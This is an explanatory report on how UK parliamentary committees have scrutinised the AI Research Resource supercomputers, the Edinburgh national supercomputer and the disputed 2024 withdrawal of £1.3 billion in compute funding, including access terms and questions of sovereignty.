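# Parliamentary scrutiny of the UK AI Research Resource and national AI compute

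## What is the AI Research Resource, and who in Parliament can examine it?

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a set of supercomputers that the British government funds and makes available for free to researchers, public bodies and smaller companies working on artificial intelligence. It started with two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Since 2023, committees of both Houses of Parliament have examined it and the wider plan for public computing. Many of their disputes with ministers depend on which machine a speaker means and how far it had progressed from a funding promise to a working computer.

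"Compute" means processors and time on them. The most important chips for AI are graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations in parallel. Their use is measured in GPU hours, with one GPU hour being one chip used for one hour. Training a large AI model takes hundreds or thousands of GPUs, connected so that they work as a single machine, sometimes for weeks. A university department that wants its own machine has to pay for the hardware, electricity, cooling and engineers. Renting from a cloud company replaces these with an hourly charge, but the total is still large. At an illustrative rate of £2 an hour, 1.4 million GPU hours, the upper limit in the largest open call of the AI Research Resource (AIRR), would cost £2.8 million. Few research grants would cover that, and a start-up would have to spend its investors' money before it knew whether its idea worked.

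The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* states that AIRR's purpose is to relieve an "acute under-provision" of specialised public compute for AI research and development. The consultancy Technopolis surveyed compute users for the government and found that national facilities supplied just under a third of academics' usage, while industry relied heavily on commercial cloud services, as reported in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Technopolis also estimated that national programmes meet about 15 per cent of the country's demand for advanced compute, but warned that its survey probably over-represented people who already use the national facilities. The 15 per cent can hardly be a share of total demand for AI compute, which Technopolis put at 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year, because Isambard-AI would supply under 48 million even if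 every chip ran day and night.

### The machines and the terms of use

The University of Bristol runs Isambard-AI at the National Composites Centre in Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 "superchips", each of which joins a GPU to a conventional processor. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is much smaller, with 1,024 Intel GPUs. In an April 2026 answer to Parliament, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that neither was fully operational in July 2024. Isambard-AI launched in July 2025. In November 2025 the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, placed Isambard-AI 11th and Dawn 92nd. A year later, Salmon noted, they were 15th and 117th, because others had built faster machines.

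On 15 October 2026 UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British research infrastructure, replaced Dawn with Zenith in the guidance for applicants. Zenith is a newer Cambridge machine built with AMD, Dell and StackHPC. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* puts government investment in those two clusters at over £350 million by 2030. In June the UK government had given about the same figure for Isambard-AI and Dawn, so it is unclear what the sum covers.

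Successful applicants receive time on a machine but no money. There have been four main routes for applying. The dates and limits below come from the UK government's guidance, its *AI open access call* and Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*.

| Route | Open to | GPU hours | Period of use | Applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, industry and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Open |
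| Rapid Access | UK-registered micro, small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Open |
| Innovator | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months | Closed January 2026 |
| AI Open Access | Projects in the government's AI for Science priority areas | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months | Closed July 2026 |

A full Gateway award is equivalent to about five chips running continuously for three months. The largest Open Access award, spread over a year, is equivalent to about 160 chips, or 3 per cent of Isambard-AI. One member of the delivery team gives each Gateway application a light review. UKRI then allocates the available compute partly by lottery, giving priority to people who have not used AIRR before.

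For companies, free computer time counts as a subsidy, so the Gateway rules limit how much of a project it can cover. When a firm is developing a product, AIRR time may cover at most 45 per cent of eligible project costs for a small firm and 25 per cent for a large one. The limits rise to 70 and 50 per cent for feasibility studies and industrial research. If the time were worth £20,000, a small firm developing a product would need a project costing at least £44,400 and would have to pay the other £24,400 itself. Academic organisations face no such limits, and universities have been the heaviest users. According to Salmon's account of the first official evaluation, 43 universities ran 414 projects.

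### What AIRR is not

AIRR is easy to confuse with the supercomputer plans for Edinburgh, partly because ministers mention them together. The "up to £2 billion" for public compute in Narayan's April answer pays for both the expansion of AIRR and a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

There have been two Edinburgh plans. The Conservative government announced the first, an £800 million exascale project, in October 2023, and the Labour government shelved it in August 2024. By then the university had spent £31 million on a building to house it, according to Robertson in *The Herald*. Whether the government had ever set aside the money for the project is disputed.

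Ministers announced the replacement, the Next National Supercomputer, in June 2025. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK’s national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* listed its funding of "up to" £750 million separately from the £1 billion promised days earlier for AI compute. According to EPCC's *Next National Supercomputing Service*, the £750 million has to cover power and operating staff as well as hardware. UKRI will own the machine, and EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, will run it. It succeeds ARCHER2, the present national research supercomputer, whose users simulate things like aircraft engines, floods and ocean temperatures. Its main job is different from AIRR's, but EPCC also expects it to do AI work, so the two overlap. Builders started on the site in June 2026, and Scottish Business News gave spring 2028 as the likely date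 for the service to begin.

Companies own private data centres and sell the capacity to whoever will pay, often customers abroad. The government can help with planning permission and grid connections, but a new private data centre in Britain does not give British researchers free computing hours. The distinction between public and private compute is not always clear in Parliament. When a member asked about progress in "scaling onshore compute", which could include private sites, Narayan's answer of 3 March 2026 began with the £2 billion for public machines.

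### Exaflops and "AI exaflops"

A computer is exascale if it can do at least a billion billion (10<sup>18</sup>) calculations a second at the precision that scientific computing uses. One exaflop is that rate; a petaflop is a thousandth of it. EPCC's *UK’s £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026) gives ARCHER2's speed as 20 million billion calculations a second, or 20 petaflops, so the new machine should be about fifty times as fast. (The Herald's 2024 article put the exascale project's aim at one billion calculations a second, which is too low by a factor of a billion.)

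The precision of the calculations matters as much as how many a computer can do. Scientific programs usually store each number in 64 bits, enough for about 16 significant digits, because a climate simulation, for example, repeats its sums so many times that small rounding errors would add up. AI training can use 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers, which hold about three digits or fewer. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and memory, so the same chip can process far more of them in the same time. An "AI exaflop" is a billion billion of these lower-precision calculations a second.

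Isambard-AI is a good case for seeing how far apart the two measures are. Nvidia rates the GPU in each superchip at about 67 trillion calculations a second in 64 bits and 3,958 trillion in 8 bits, the second figure assuming a shortcut that skips zeros. For the whole machine that gives:

- in 64 bits, 5,448 × 67 trillion ≈ 0.37 exaflops
- in 8 bits, 5,448 × 3,958 trillion ≈ 21.6 "AI exaflops"

The same computer can therefore be well short of exascale by one measure and more than twenty times past it by the other. There is no fixed conversion rate between the two measures because the ratio differs from chip to chip. If a minister says that AIRR has 21 AI exaflops and Edinburgh has one exaflop, those figures don't show that AIRR is more powerful for a climate scientist's work.

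### What Parliament can compel

Committees can get answers on the record and follow up on them, but they cannot order the government to spend anything. Only ministers can propose spending, and the House of Commons as a whole votes on it.

A select committee, a group of MPs or peers, takes evidence on a subject and publishes a report with recommendations. The government must respond, by convention within two months, but it can reject the recommendations. In practice the timetable slips a little. The Public Accounts Committee reported on UKRI on 23 July 2025, and the government replied on 15 October, twelve weeks later, after the summer recess. The publications list for the Public Accounts Committee's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) also includes a letter from UKRI's chief executive from the following February, so correspondence continued after the government's reply.

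Committees also question people in public. A Commons committee can formally summon witnesses and papers, but it cannot summon ministers, because they sit in one House or the other and only that House can order a member to attend. Ministers attend by convention. Peter Kyle made his first select committee appearance as science secretary in the Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology* (2024).

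Committee chairs can get answers more quickly by letter. On 4 September, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, gave Narayan two weeks to answer her letter and told him that she meant to publish it with his reply (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). When the chair of the business committee, Liam Byrne, wrote about AI regulation that month, Narayan (2026) answered within a week, but his reply was thin, with a few paragraphs and a copy of a newspaper article he had written.

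Any MP or peer can put a written question, which a minister must answer in print. The rules don't require the answer to be useful, and ministers may decline if finding the information would cost too much. Asked in January 2026 whether the department had plans for potential uses of Isambard, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described the resource and said that more than 350 projects were running on it. Six days later Lloyd (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gave the Lords the same opening paragraphs in reply to a different question, about widening access. Narrow questions get more useful answers. When asked for each machine's capacity on three dates, a minister admitted that neither was fully working in July 2024.

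In either chamber, members can hold debates, which require a minister to reply but not to act, and ask urgent questions, which bring a minister to the House at short notice. Peers used one in July 2026 to press for clarity on science and AI funding (Saran, 2026, *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*).

The National Audit Office (NAO) is the body best placed to establish the facts. It audits departments' accounts for Parliament, is independent of government, and has a legal right to see departments' papers. It may judge whether the public got value for money, but not whether the policy was a good one. Its reports usually lead to a hearing of the Public Accounts Committee, where the department's top civil servant answers personally for the spending. This happened in 2026 with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The National Audit Office's *DSIT’s investment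 in research infrastructure* (2026), published on 13 March, criticised slow progress on the new national supercomputer, and the committee called for evidence by 14 May. The Public Accounts Committee's *Investment in research infrastructure* (2026), the transcript for 11 June, records MPs questioning Emran Mian, DSIT's permanent secretary, with the head of the NAO and a Treasury official present. Within six weeks of that hearing, the government had announced the end of DSIT.

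### After DSIT: which committee covers AIRR

Andy Burnham abolished DSIT on becoming prime minister in July 2026. The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, dated 22 July, split DSIT's work between the Cabinet Office, an enlarged culture department and a renamed business department, the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST), but did not mention compute. Three ministers settled where it would go in a letter on 8 September. According to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026), the letter puts AI growth, investment and infrastructure under BIST, and the AI Security Institute and a taskforce on overall AI strategy under the prime minister's office. Narayan sits in both BIST and the prime minister's office. AIRR went to BIST, whose officials now help UKRI decide who gets time on it.

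The Commons committees then changed to match the departments. Until then, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee had shadowed DSIT, and so had covered AIRR. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that, under a change due before the Commons on 14 September, this committee would become the Science and Technology Committee and its official remit would cover only the Government Office for Science, which advises ministers on scientific evidence. It now has that name and Onwurah still chairs it, but it no longer shadows a department. The Business and Trade Committee, chaired by Byrne, became the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee and took over scrutiny of BIST and its associated bodies, including UKRI. It is now the lead Commons committee for AIRR.

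It is unclear how the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee will handle AIRR. In October it opened a long-running AI inquiry and promised to track commitments and "revisit unanswered questions", but its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) is about safety and regulation and does not mention public compute. The Public Accounts Committee and the Lords Science and Technology Committee can still examine AIRR after the end of DSIT, because the first scrutinises spending in every department and the second covers a subject rather than a ministry.

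### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- March 2023: The independent Future of Compute review calls for an exascale computer and a national AI research resource.
- September 2023: The government names Bristol as the site of Isambard-AI.
- October 2023: The government announces the Edinburgh exascale project.
- August 2024: The new Labour government drops £1.3 billion of computing plans, the Edinburgh project among them.
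- 5 November 2024: The Lords Science and Technology Committee questions Peter Kyle.
- January 2025: The AI Opportunities Action Plan sets the aim of expanding AIRR twentyfold by 2030.
- June 2025: Ministers promise £1 billion for AI compute and up to £750 million for a new Edinburgh machine.
- July 2025: Isambard-AI launches, and the government publishes its Compute Roadmap.
- November 2025: DSIT sets up the Sovereign AI Unit, with up to £500 million behind it.
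- 13 March 2026: The NAO reports on research infrastructure.
- 11 June 2026: The Public Accounts Committee questions DSIT and UKRI on that report.
- 25 June 2026: EPCC announces the start of building work in Edinburgh.
- 22 July 2026: The government sets out how it will divide DSIT's work.
- 30 July 2026: UKRI (2026) abandons open procurement for a £275 million national supercomputer contract, citing national security.
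- 8 September 2026: Three ministers write to the science committee about who now does what.
- 14 September 2026: The Commons is due to approve the new committee structure.
- 15 September 2026: The science committee takes evidence on DSIT's abolition.
- 13 October 2026: The BIST Committee opens its AI inquiry.
- 15 October 2026: UKRI replaces Dawn with Zenith in its offer to applicants.
- November 2026: BIST publishes the first evaluation of AIRR.

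## What have committees said public AI compute should do?

Committees first focused on who could afford compute. They have since asked ministers to let researchers and small companies use public machines on fair terms. Increasingly, they also ask ministers to make sure no foreign government or company can cut off the UK's access to compute. Ministers have given more detail about funding than about terms of use.

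### Access for researchers and small companies

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee opened an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022. Its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023), listed access to compute as the fifth of twelve challenges for policymakers, because developing powerful AI takes so much computing that only a few organisations can do it. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told MPs that university researchers risked falling behind private developers as the requirement kept growing. In two paragraphs on the subject, the committee noted the government's plans for an exascale computer and a dedicated AI resource but asked for nothing more. It published the government's reply on 16 November 2023.

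The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses on the systems behind chatbots for its report *Large language models and generative AI*, published on 2 February 2024. Its general criticism was that the government had shifted its focus too far towards AI safety. The committee argued that Britain could not lead on safety for long without companies and universities to attract and train the experts, and it listed compute first among the things they needed.

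The committee said ministers had announced £900 million for the exascale machine and AIRR in March 2023 and £500 million more that November. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told peers that this gave Britain the right "ingredients". The committee noted that Microsoft alone was spending £2.5 billion on British data centres over three years. Muffy Calder, a former chief scientific adviser for Scotland, wanted a "national resource" with fair access for academics, because universities were being priced out of work on large language models. Jeremy Silver, the head of Digital Catapult, which helps technology companies to grow, accepted that the government could not match the big companies' spending. He thought it would get the most for its money by opening the new machines to smaller firms. Rachel Coldicutt of Careful Industries, a technology research consultancy, worried that new facilities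 would overload local electricity grids. She suggested running the facilities on surplus renewable power.

The committee welcomed the new public machines and said that more were needed, but it doubted that the government could afford to keep up with the leading countries. It therefore recommended more incentives for private investment in compute, with energy efficiency built into them. It also said that UKRI and DSIT must give both researchers and small and medium-sized firms access to high-end facilities "on fair terms". It did not define "fair", which could mean a low price, a guaranteed share of computing hours or a neutral queue, and each of those would favour different applicants.

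Donelan (2024), then science secretary, sent the government's response on 17 April. She cited £300 million for AIRR's first two machines, a further £500 million to expand it through a competitive procurement, and the exascale computer in Edinburgh. On energy efficiency, she pointed to liquid cooling and discussions with National Grid. She listed private investments that Microsoft and Google had already announced but offered no new incentive to attract others. Her only answer on fair terms was a general aim of providing compute to researchers and businesses.

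Donelan wrote in her covering letter that the government had "invested" £1.5 billion in compute, but the attached response said it had "committed" that sum during 2023. "Committed" was closer to the truth, because a new government dropped £1.3 billion of computing plans in August 2024.

Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, did not press for the missing terms. In her letter of 2 May, Stowell (2024) welcomed the work to "expand compute" and promised to keep it under review, but she complained only about copyright, competition and university funding. Donelan (2024) replied a fortnight later, thanking her for recognising the work on compute but saying nothing more about it. Peers did not debate the report until 21 November 2024 (Hansard, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*, 2024), after the change of government and the cancellations.

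The Commons committee did ask for the terms. By the time of its final report, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), which it published on 28 May with a general election approaching, its position had hardened. In 2023 it had observed that few organisations could get enough compute. Now it called "democratising and widening access" a prerequisite for competitive industry and research. The government had also made a promise that the committee could hold it to: in the March 2024 Budget, ministers had said that they would set out how they would manage access to the public machines. The committee was concerned that they had not yet done so. It asked the government, or whichever one followed it, for three things:

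- an action plan, with deliverables, for AIRR and the wider cluster of supercomputers
- the terms on which researchers and start-ups could use them
- a feasibility study for a "National Compute Cluster" open to the same users

It is not clear how the last of these would have differed from AIRR, and the committee did not explain.

The Labour government responded more than seven months later. The committee's successor published the response on 10 January 2025, again under the title *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025). Whittaker's summary for the law firm Burges Salmon, *Governance of AI*, lists improving and expanding AIRR among the subjects covered. According to Whittaker, ministers mostly addressed the twelve challenges by describing work already under way. He refers readers to the AI Opportunities Action Plan for timings. In their response to that plan, on the UK government's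 *AI Opportunities Action Plan* page, ministers said that researchers and smaller firms would begin using Isambard-AI and Dawn in early 2025. They also promised a long-term compute strategy.

That strategy was the UK government's *UK compute roadmap* of July 2025. One of its ten points was a set of National Supercomputing Centres to look after datasets, write software and train users. In a statement on 21 July (Parallel Parliament, 2025), ministers said that a new allocation model would follow national priorities and include dedicated access for the government's Sovereign AI Unit and for the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. This partly answered the Commons committee, which had asked for terms fourteen months earlier. It did not fit well with what the Lords had wanted, because hours reserved for two government units are not available to universities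 and small firms. In November the UK government (2025) told Parliament that it would offer more free compute to British researchers and start-ups by expanding access to AIRR.

The Lords committee had meanwhile returned to the needs of smaller companies in *AI and creative technology scaleups* (HL Paper 71), which covers firms that have outgrown the start-up stage. In the debate of 13 June 2025, recorded in Hansard as *AI and Creative Technologies (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2025), Stowell told peers that the report drew heavily on earlier inquiries, especially the one on large language models. A start-up can test an idea with a three-month AIRR award, but AIRR does not offer the year-round computing that a scaleup with paying customers needs.

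### What "sovereign" has meant

In February 2024 the Lords committee used "sovereign" mainly to describe a language model rather than computing hardware. It recommended that the government explore acquiring a large language model under public control, because it feared that Britain would otherwise depend on a few overseas technology firms. Buying a commercial model would be quick and cheap, but the government would have little oversight of its safeguards, biases or data handling. Building one from scratch would give the government more control, but the research would be expensive and risky, and the committee thought government was poorly suited to run it. The committee preferred that the government commission an outside developer to train a model to government standards and license it to run on secure government computers. Departments could then adapt smaller versions for their own work.

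The committee also suggested that the government might open high-end facilities to researchers and companies working on national priorities. The AI Council, a government advisory group that ministers had since disbanded, had called for something similar, which it named a "proving ground". AIRR is much closer to this kind of facility than to a government chatbot.

Viscount Camrose, then the AI minister, told the committee that he saw the advantages of a sovereign model "in principle" but would "wait for the evidence". Two months after the report, Donelan rejected the idea for now. She wrote that the market was immature and changing very quickly, so a sovereign model was "not suitable" and perhaps not feasible, and that the infrastructure to sustain one would be expensive. The government would work on openly available models for its own use and keep the question under review. This was a reasonable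 answer about the model, but it left open what the openly available models would run on. If they ran on a foreign company's cloud, the dependence that worried the committee would remain. Stowell did not raise the subject again in her letter.

In their January 2025 response to the Action Plan, ministers used "sovereign compute" to mean public computing hardware, which they distinguished from more than £25 billion of private investment in data centres.

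The Commons committee took a wider view in its July 2026 report on technology sovereignty. According to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026), MPs warned that foreign powers could cut British scientists off from key technologies in space, AI and quantum computing, and recent American restrictions had made the danger seem more real. The committee asked ministers to explain how the country would rely less on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems, and called for an "over-arching plan". By convention a reply was due in September, but DSIT no longer existed by then.

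### How well the arguments stand up

Research access is the easiest use of public compute to justify. Unlike a company, a university group studying why a model makes mistakes usually can't hope to earn back what it spends on compute, so much of that work won't happen without public support.

AIRR was too small to put universities level with the leading companies. Epoch, an AI research group, told the Lords committee that building and maintaining the infrastructure for large language models would cost $300 million to $600 million. Donelan's £300 million for the original AIRR was about $380 million at the exchange rate in her response. On Epoch's estimate, the whole resource was about big enough for one serious language-model project. AIRR can support a large number of projects that need tens or hundreds of chips, which is a good enough reason to have it, but building a sovereign model is a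 different aim that competes for the same computing time.

A sceptic could still ask why the government should own the computers. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society, counts vouchers and subsidies for commercial computing as a form of public compute, and gives India's AI programme as an example. A researcher with a voucher can choose the chips that suit the project, and the government stops paying when the project ends. If the government buys its own machine, it pays for the chips whether or not anyone uses them, and they are out of date within a few years.

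Whether renting is cheaper depends mostly on how busy the public machine would be. At the earlier illustrative price of £2 an hour, and with Isambard-AI's maximum output of 47.7 million GPU hours a year:

- renting all of those hours would cost 47.7 million × £2 ≈ £95 million a year
- £300 million would therefore rent about 3.1 years of Isambard-AI's full output
- if researchers needed only half the hours, it would last about 6.3 years

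Supercomputers usually have a working life of about five years. At this rental price, owning a machine would be cheaper than renting if it were busy throughout that time, but not if it stood idle half the time. If the rental price fell to £1 an hour, renting would be cheaper even if the owned machine were always busy. This comparison is rough because the £300 million also bought Dawn, whose computing hours would strengthen the case for owning, while a rental price includes electricity and staff, which an owner may have to pay for separately.

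Epoch estimated that renting enough compute to train one large model would cost $40 million to $100 million, compared with $300 million to $600 million for the infrastructure. On those figures, a government should rent if it wants one model but might do better to build if it plans to train six or eight. The Lords committee cautioned that renting compute on that scale might not be possible. Commercial suppliers can also prioritise larger customers over universities with vouchers when chips are scarce.

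For research access alone, renting is a serious alternative, and a mixture may well be best, with a public machine for steady demand and cloud vouchers for the peaks. Renting does much less for the other aims, because most of the money would go to the large cloud companies whose position worried the committees.

The competition argument is weaker than the committees made it sound. They reasoned that if only a few companies can afford compute, only a few will build powerful AI, and that public machines let others in. But the leading companies control more than compute. The Commons committee itself quoted Sarah Cardell, the head of the Competition and Markets Authority, who had warned that these firms also control the routes by which AI products reach customers. A start-up can develop a model on AIRR for free and still have to rent from one of the big cloud companies to sell it. The firm may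 also leave Britain. Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, told the Lords committee that the country had long had trouble keeping its businesses. Free hours can let a small firm find out whether its idea works before it has to raise much money. That probably helps some good companies to start, but the effect is modest, and the regulator's power to block mergers and fine companies for abusing their position looks more important.

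Independence from foreign suppliers is difficult because AIRR's machines use chips from Nvidia, Intel and AMD, which are all American. If the US government stopped exports, Britain could not replace or expand those machines with the same equipment. Britain therefore has no sovereign compute if "sovereign" means that no foreign permission is needed at any stage.

That is too strict a test, I would say, for a practical policy.

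A publicly owned computer would keep running if a foreign company stopped selling chips, whereas work on a foreign cloud service would stop the day the company ended it. Repairs and software updates would become harder and the computer would slowly fall behind, but its users would have some years to find another supplier. Public ownership therefore gives the UK time, which is useful in a dispute between governments, but doesn't make it independent of foreign suppliers.

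It also covers only part of the Commons committee's concerns in 2026. A scientist who loses access to an American AI model needs another model as well as a computer. A public machine could run a model that its developer has released for anyone to download, so the two policies work best together. However, keeping some capacity free for such an emergency would cost money and leave the machine idle part of the time, and idle time is what makes owning a machine poor value.

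### Does Britain lack machines, or access to them?

On 23 November 2026 the Lords Science and Technology Committee announced an inquiry into the UK's computing infrastructure. The committee is asking whether the country lacks machines or access to the ones it has. Earlier committees had tended not to separate these problems. In 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee asked for more capacity and fairer access in consecutive paragraphs, without deciding which mattered more.

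The two problems need different remedies. If good projects are waiting while the machines run at full capacity, the government has to build or rent more. Technopolis's estimate that national programmes meet only a small share of demand suggests such a shortage, though the estimate has weaknesses. UKRI's use of a lottery for the smallest awards also suggests that there aren't enough hours for all the suitable applicants.

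More chips will not help much if computing hours are going unused while potential users stay away. A small company may be unable to pay its required share of a project, or may need computing for longer than an award lasts. Software can also be an obstacle, because many AI programs are written for Nvidia chips. A team that gets time on a machine with Intel or AMD chips may have to spend part of a three-month award getting its code to run. An engineer who knows the machine could help that team more than additional GPUs would.

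## Did the government cut £1.3 billion in 2024, or had the money never existed?

Labour won the general election on 4 July 2024. Within about a month, the new government had dropped its predecessor's plans to spend £800 million on the Edinburgh exascale project and £500 million on expanding AIRR. Conservatives called this a cut, but Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, answered that there had been nothing to cut. The evidence published since supports his claim that the Treasury had not provided the money, though he was wrong that there was no project, because Edinburgh already had a site, a building and a design.

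### What the government dropped and what it kept

BBC News made the decision public at the start of August in *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. DSIT told the BBC that the previous government had promised the money but never allocated it in the department's budget. The trade body techUK asked for "new proposals quickly", and the head of Edinburgh University sought an urgent meeting with Kyle.

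AIRR kept the £300 million for its first two machines, Isambard-AI and Dawn. DSIT had already distributed that money, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*. Funding for the next stage of AIRR was uncertain. DSIT said it would consider any further compute spending as part of the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which the entrepreneur Matt Clifford had just begun to write.

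### The sums, 2023 to 2024

Ministers announce a sum in public, a department commits to spending it, and the Treasury allocates it by putting it in the department's budget. The department can count on the money only after the Treasury has allocated it.

Jeremy Hunt, then chancellor, told MPs in his Budget speech of 15 March 2023, "I today commit around £900 million of funding", as quoted in Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. The Treasury was more careful in the Budget document, which made the investment "subject to the usual business case processes", a condition noted in SCL's *Tech aspects of 2023 Budget* (2023). A business case sets out what a department wants to buy, what it will cost and why it is worth the money, and the purchase can't go ahead until the government approves it.

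UKRI's *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* gives AIRR's share of the £900 million as £100 million, which leaves £800 million for the exascale machine. On 1 November 2023 ministers tripled AIRR's share to £300 million, including £225 million for Isambard-AI. Three weeks later they promised AIRR another £500 million over two years (UK Government, *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor’s 2023 Autumn Statement*, 2023).

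| Date of announcement | Sum | Purpose | Stage reached by July 2024 | Decision in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | £800 million | Exascale computer | Announced and committed | Dropped |
| March 2023 | £100 million | AIRR | Allocated | Kept |
| 1 November 2023 | £200 million | AIRR | Allocated | Kept |
| 22 November 2023 | £500 million | Expansion of AIRR | Announced and committed | Dropped |

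It was not obvious at the time whether the extra £200 million for AIRR came on top of the £900 million or out of it. The two readings give different totals:

- on top: £900 million + £200 million + £500 million = £1.6 billion
- out of it: £900 million + £500 million = £1.4 billion

Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement* reported that the Treasury put total planned investment at "more than £1.5 billion" that November, so the extra money must have been in addition to earlier commitments. DSIT's figures from August 2024 support this, since the £1.3 billion it dropped and the £300 million it kept also add up to £1.6 billion. The new government had withdrawn about four-fifths of what the old one had announced.

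Ministers had unveiled the dropped £500 million within the previous twelve months, but the dropped £800 million dated from the March 2023 Budget. The BBC incorrectly reported that both sums had been unveiled within those twelve months. In October 2023 ministers announced only the supercomputer's location. Edinburgh was still just the "preferred location", and delivery depended on "full business case approval", according to UKRI's *Preferred location for new supercomputer announced*.

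### Kyle's evidence to the Lords

Kyle gave his fullest account on 5 November 2024, in the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024). Lord Wei asked whether the government planned to replace the projects, "leaving aside the politics of whether they were funded". Kyle refused to leave it aside. Nobody, he said, had been able to show him "a single piece of paper with DSIT written on the top" that confirmed the funding. He had not cut anything, because the programme "did not exist in the first place". He described three choices:

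- take the £1.3 billion, or the £800 million for Edinburgh alone, from other parts of his department's budget
- carry on with the "smoke and mirrors" and keep talking about the project without admitting that it had no money
- try to find more money, which "just simply was not there"

Kyle did none of these and withdrew the promises. He could also have left the Edinburgh project in the approvals process until the Budget of 30 October, less than three months after the decision became public. He told the same hearing that this Budget had raised his department's research funding by 8.5 per cent in real terms. Lord Wei then asked about visas, and the committee did not ask whether Kyle had tried to get any of that funding for Edinburgh.

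Some of Kyle's claims were too strong. He told peers that prime ministers and chancellors had announced large programmes "verbally", but the Treasury had printed the £900 million in the Budget document and DSIT had repeated it in a press release, though a press release doesn't show that the Treasury had provided the money. He made a better argument in the Commons on 14 May 2025, when he said that "not a single letter" about the money had gone from the Treasury to his department. Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary records, includes the exchange in *Oral Answers to Questions* (2025).

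An unnamed government source gave the Financial Times a different reason for the decision, according to The Herald's *Edinburgh uni supercomputer made little strategic sense*. The source said the Edinburgh machine made "little strategic sense" because it was meant more for scientific simulation than for AI. Kyle told the Lords that dislike of the project was not why he dropped it. A lack of money explains both the Edinburgh decision and the loss of the £500 million for AIRR. The source's objection may well have counted against Edinburgh, but it cannot explain the AIRR loss, because all of that money was for AI.

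### The Conservative case

Members asked Conservative ministers several times where the money was. A week after the March 2023 Budget, a member asked George Freeman, then science minister, which department's budget the £900 million would come from, and when. In his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2023), he didn't name a budget but said that spending would start that year, subject to business case approval, and that details would follow.

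A year later a member asked what proportion of the £900 million the government had allocated as of 12 March 2024. Andrew Griffith, who had succeeded Freeman, replied on 15 March that the government had "committed funding of £900m" and was investing £300 million in AIRR. His answer, in Parallel Parliament's *ICT* (2024), gave no proportion. Another minister gave a similar answer to almost the same question in the months before the election, also recorded on Parallel Parliament. Both ministers were asked about allocation and replied about commitment. This is fairly good evidence that the Treasury had not allocated the whole sum, because if it had, they could easily have said so and would have been glad to.

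Procurement had not started either. At the end of April 2024 the technology minister Saqib Bhatti told Parliament that the government was still talking to possible suppliers to decide how to deliver the machine.

In opposition the Conservatives went further. Alan Mak, the shadow science secretary, said in the Commons exchange of May 2025 that the project had been "fully funded" and that Kyle knew it. He accused Labour of cancelling investment in technology while the United States, Germany and Japan were increasing theirs. This is the clearest statement of the Conservative position in Hansard, but Mak offered no document or budget line to support it.

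Griffith had given more detailed arguments to journalists in August 2024. He told the BBC that when the election was called, officials expected DSIT to underspend its budget for the year. He gave no figure, and one year's underspend would have done little to fund a machine whose costs would run for several years. Griffith also pointed out that his government had raised public research spending to a record £20 billion a year. In a post quoted in Morningstar's *UK government cuts GBP1.3 billion of UK tech and AI funding*, he said AI and exascale computing had both benefited. They may have, but a total for all research does not show how much was allocated to the Edinburgh machine.

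His best argument was that it was a "misrepresentation" to describe the project as unfunded, because the plan had always been to account for the investment in the autumn 2024 Budget. This is a reasonable defence of the promise, but in making it he conceded Kyle's main point, since money that a future Budget was going to provide was not yet in the department's accounts.

### How far both accounts can be true

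The government's planning cycle explains much of the disagreement. The Treasury had set departments' budgets only as far as March 2025, and UKRI hoped to have the first part of the Edinburgh machine installed that year. Most of the £800 million would therefore have been spent in years for which no department yet had a budget. Governments often announce long projects before budgeting for them in full, and find the money at the next spending review. UKRI was open about the risk. Its published position was that a large computer project would "only proceed once funding has been identified".

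A Conservative minister could thus honestly say in March 2024 that the government was committed to the machine, and Kyle could honestly say in August that he had no money for it. "Fully funded" and "did not exist" were both wrong, as far as anyone has shown. UKRI itself described the exascale project in September 2024 as "paused, not cancelled", which implies that a project had existed.

One doubt remains about Kyle's account, because DSIT in August and the junior minister Feryal Clark on 17 September said that the project had received no *new* funding. That would still be true if DSIT or UKRI had meant to pay some early costs from existing research budgets, which is roughly what Griffith implied. Kyle ruled this out when he told peers that the Treasury had allocated nothing "at all", but neither side has published the papers that would confirm it.

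### What Edinburgh had already done

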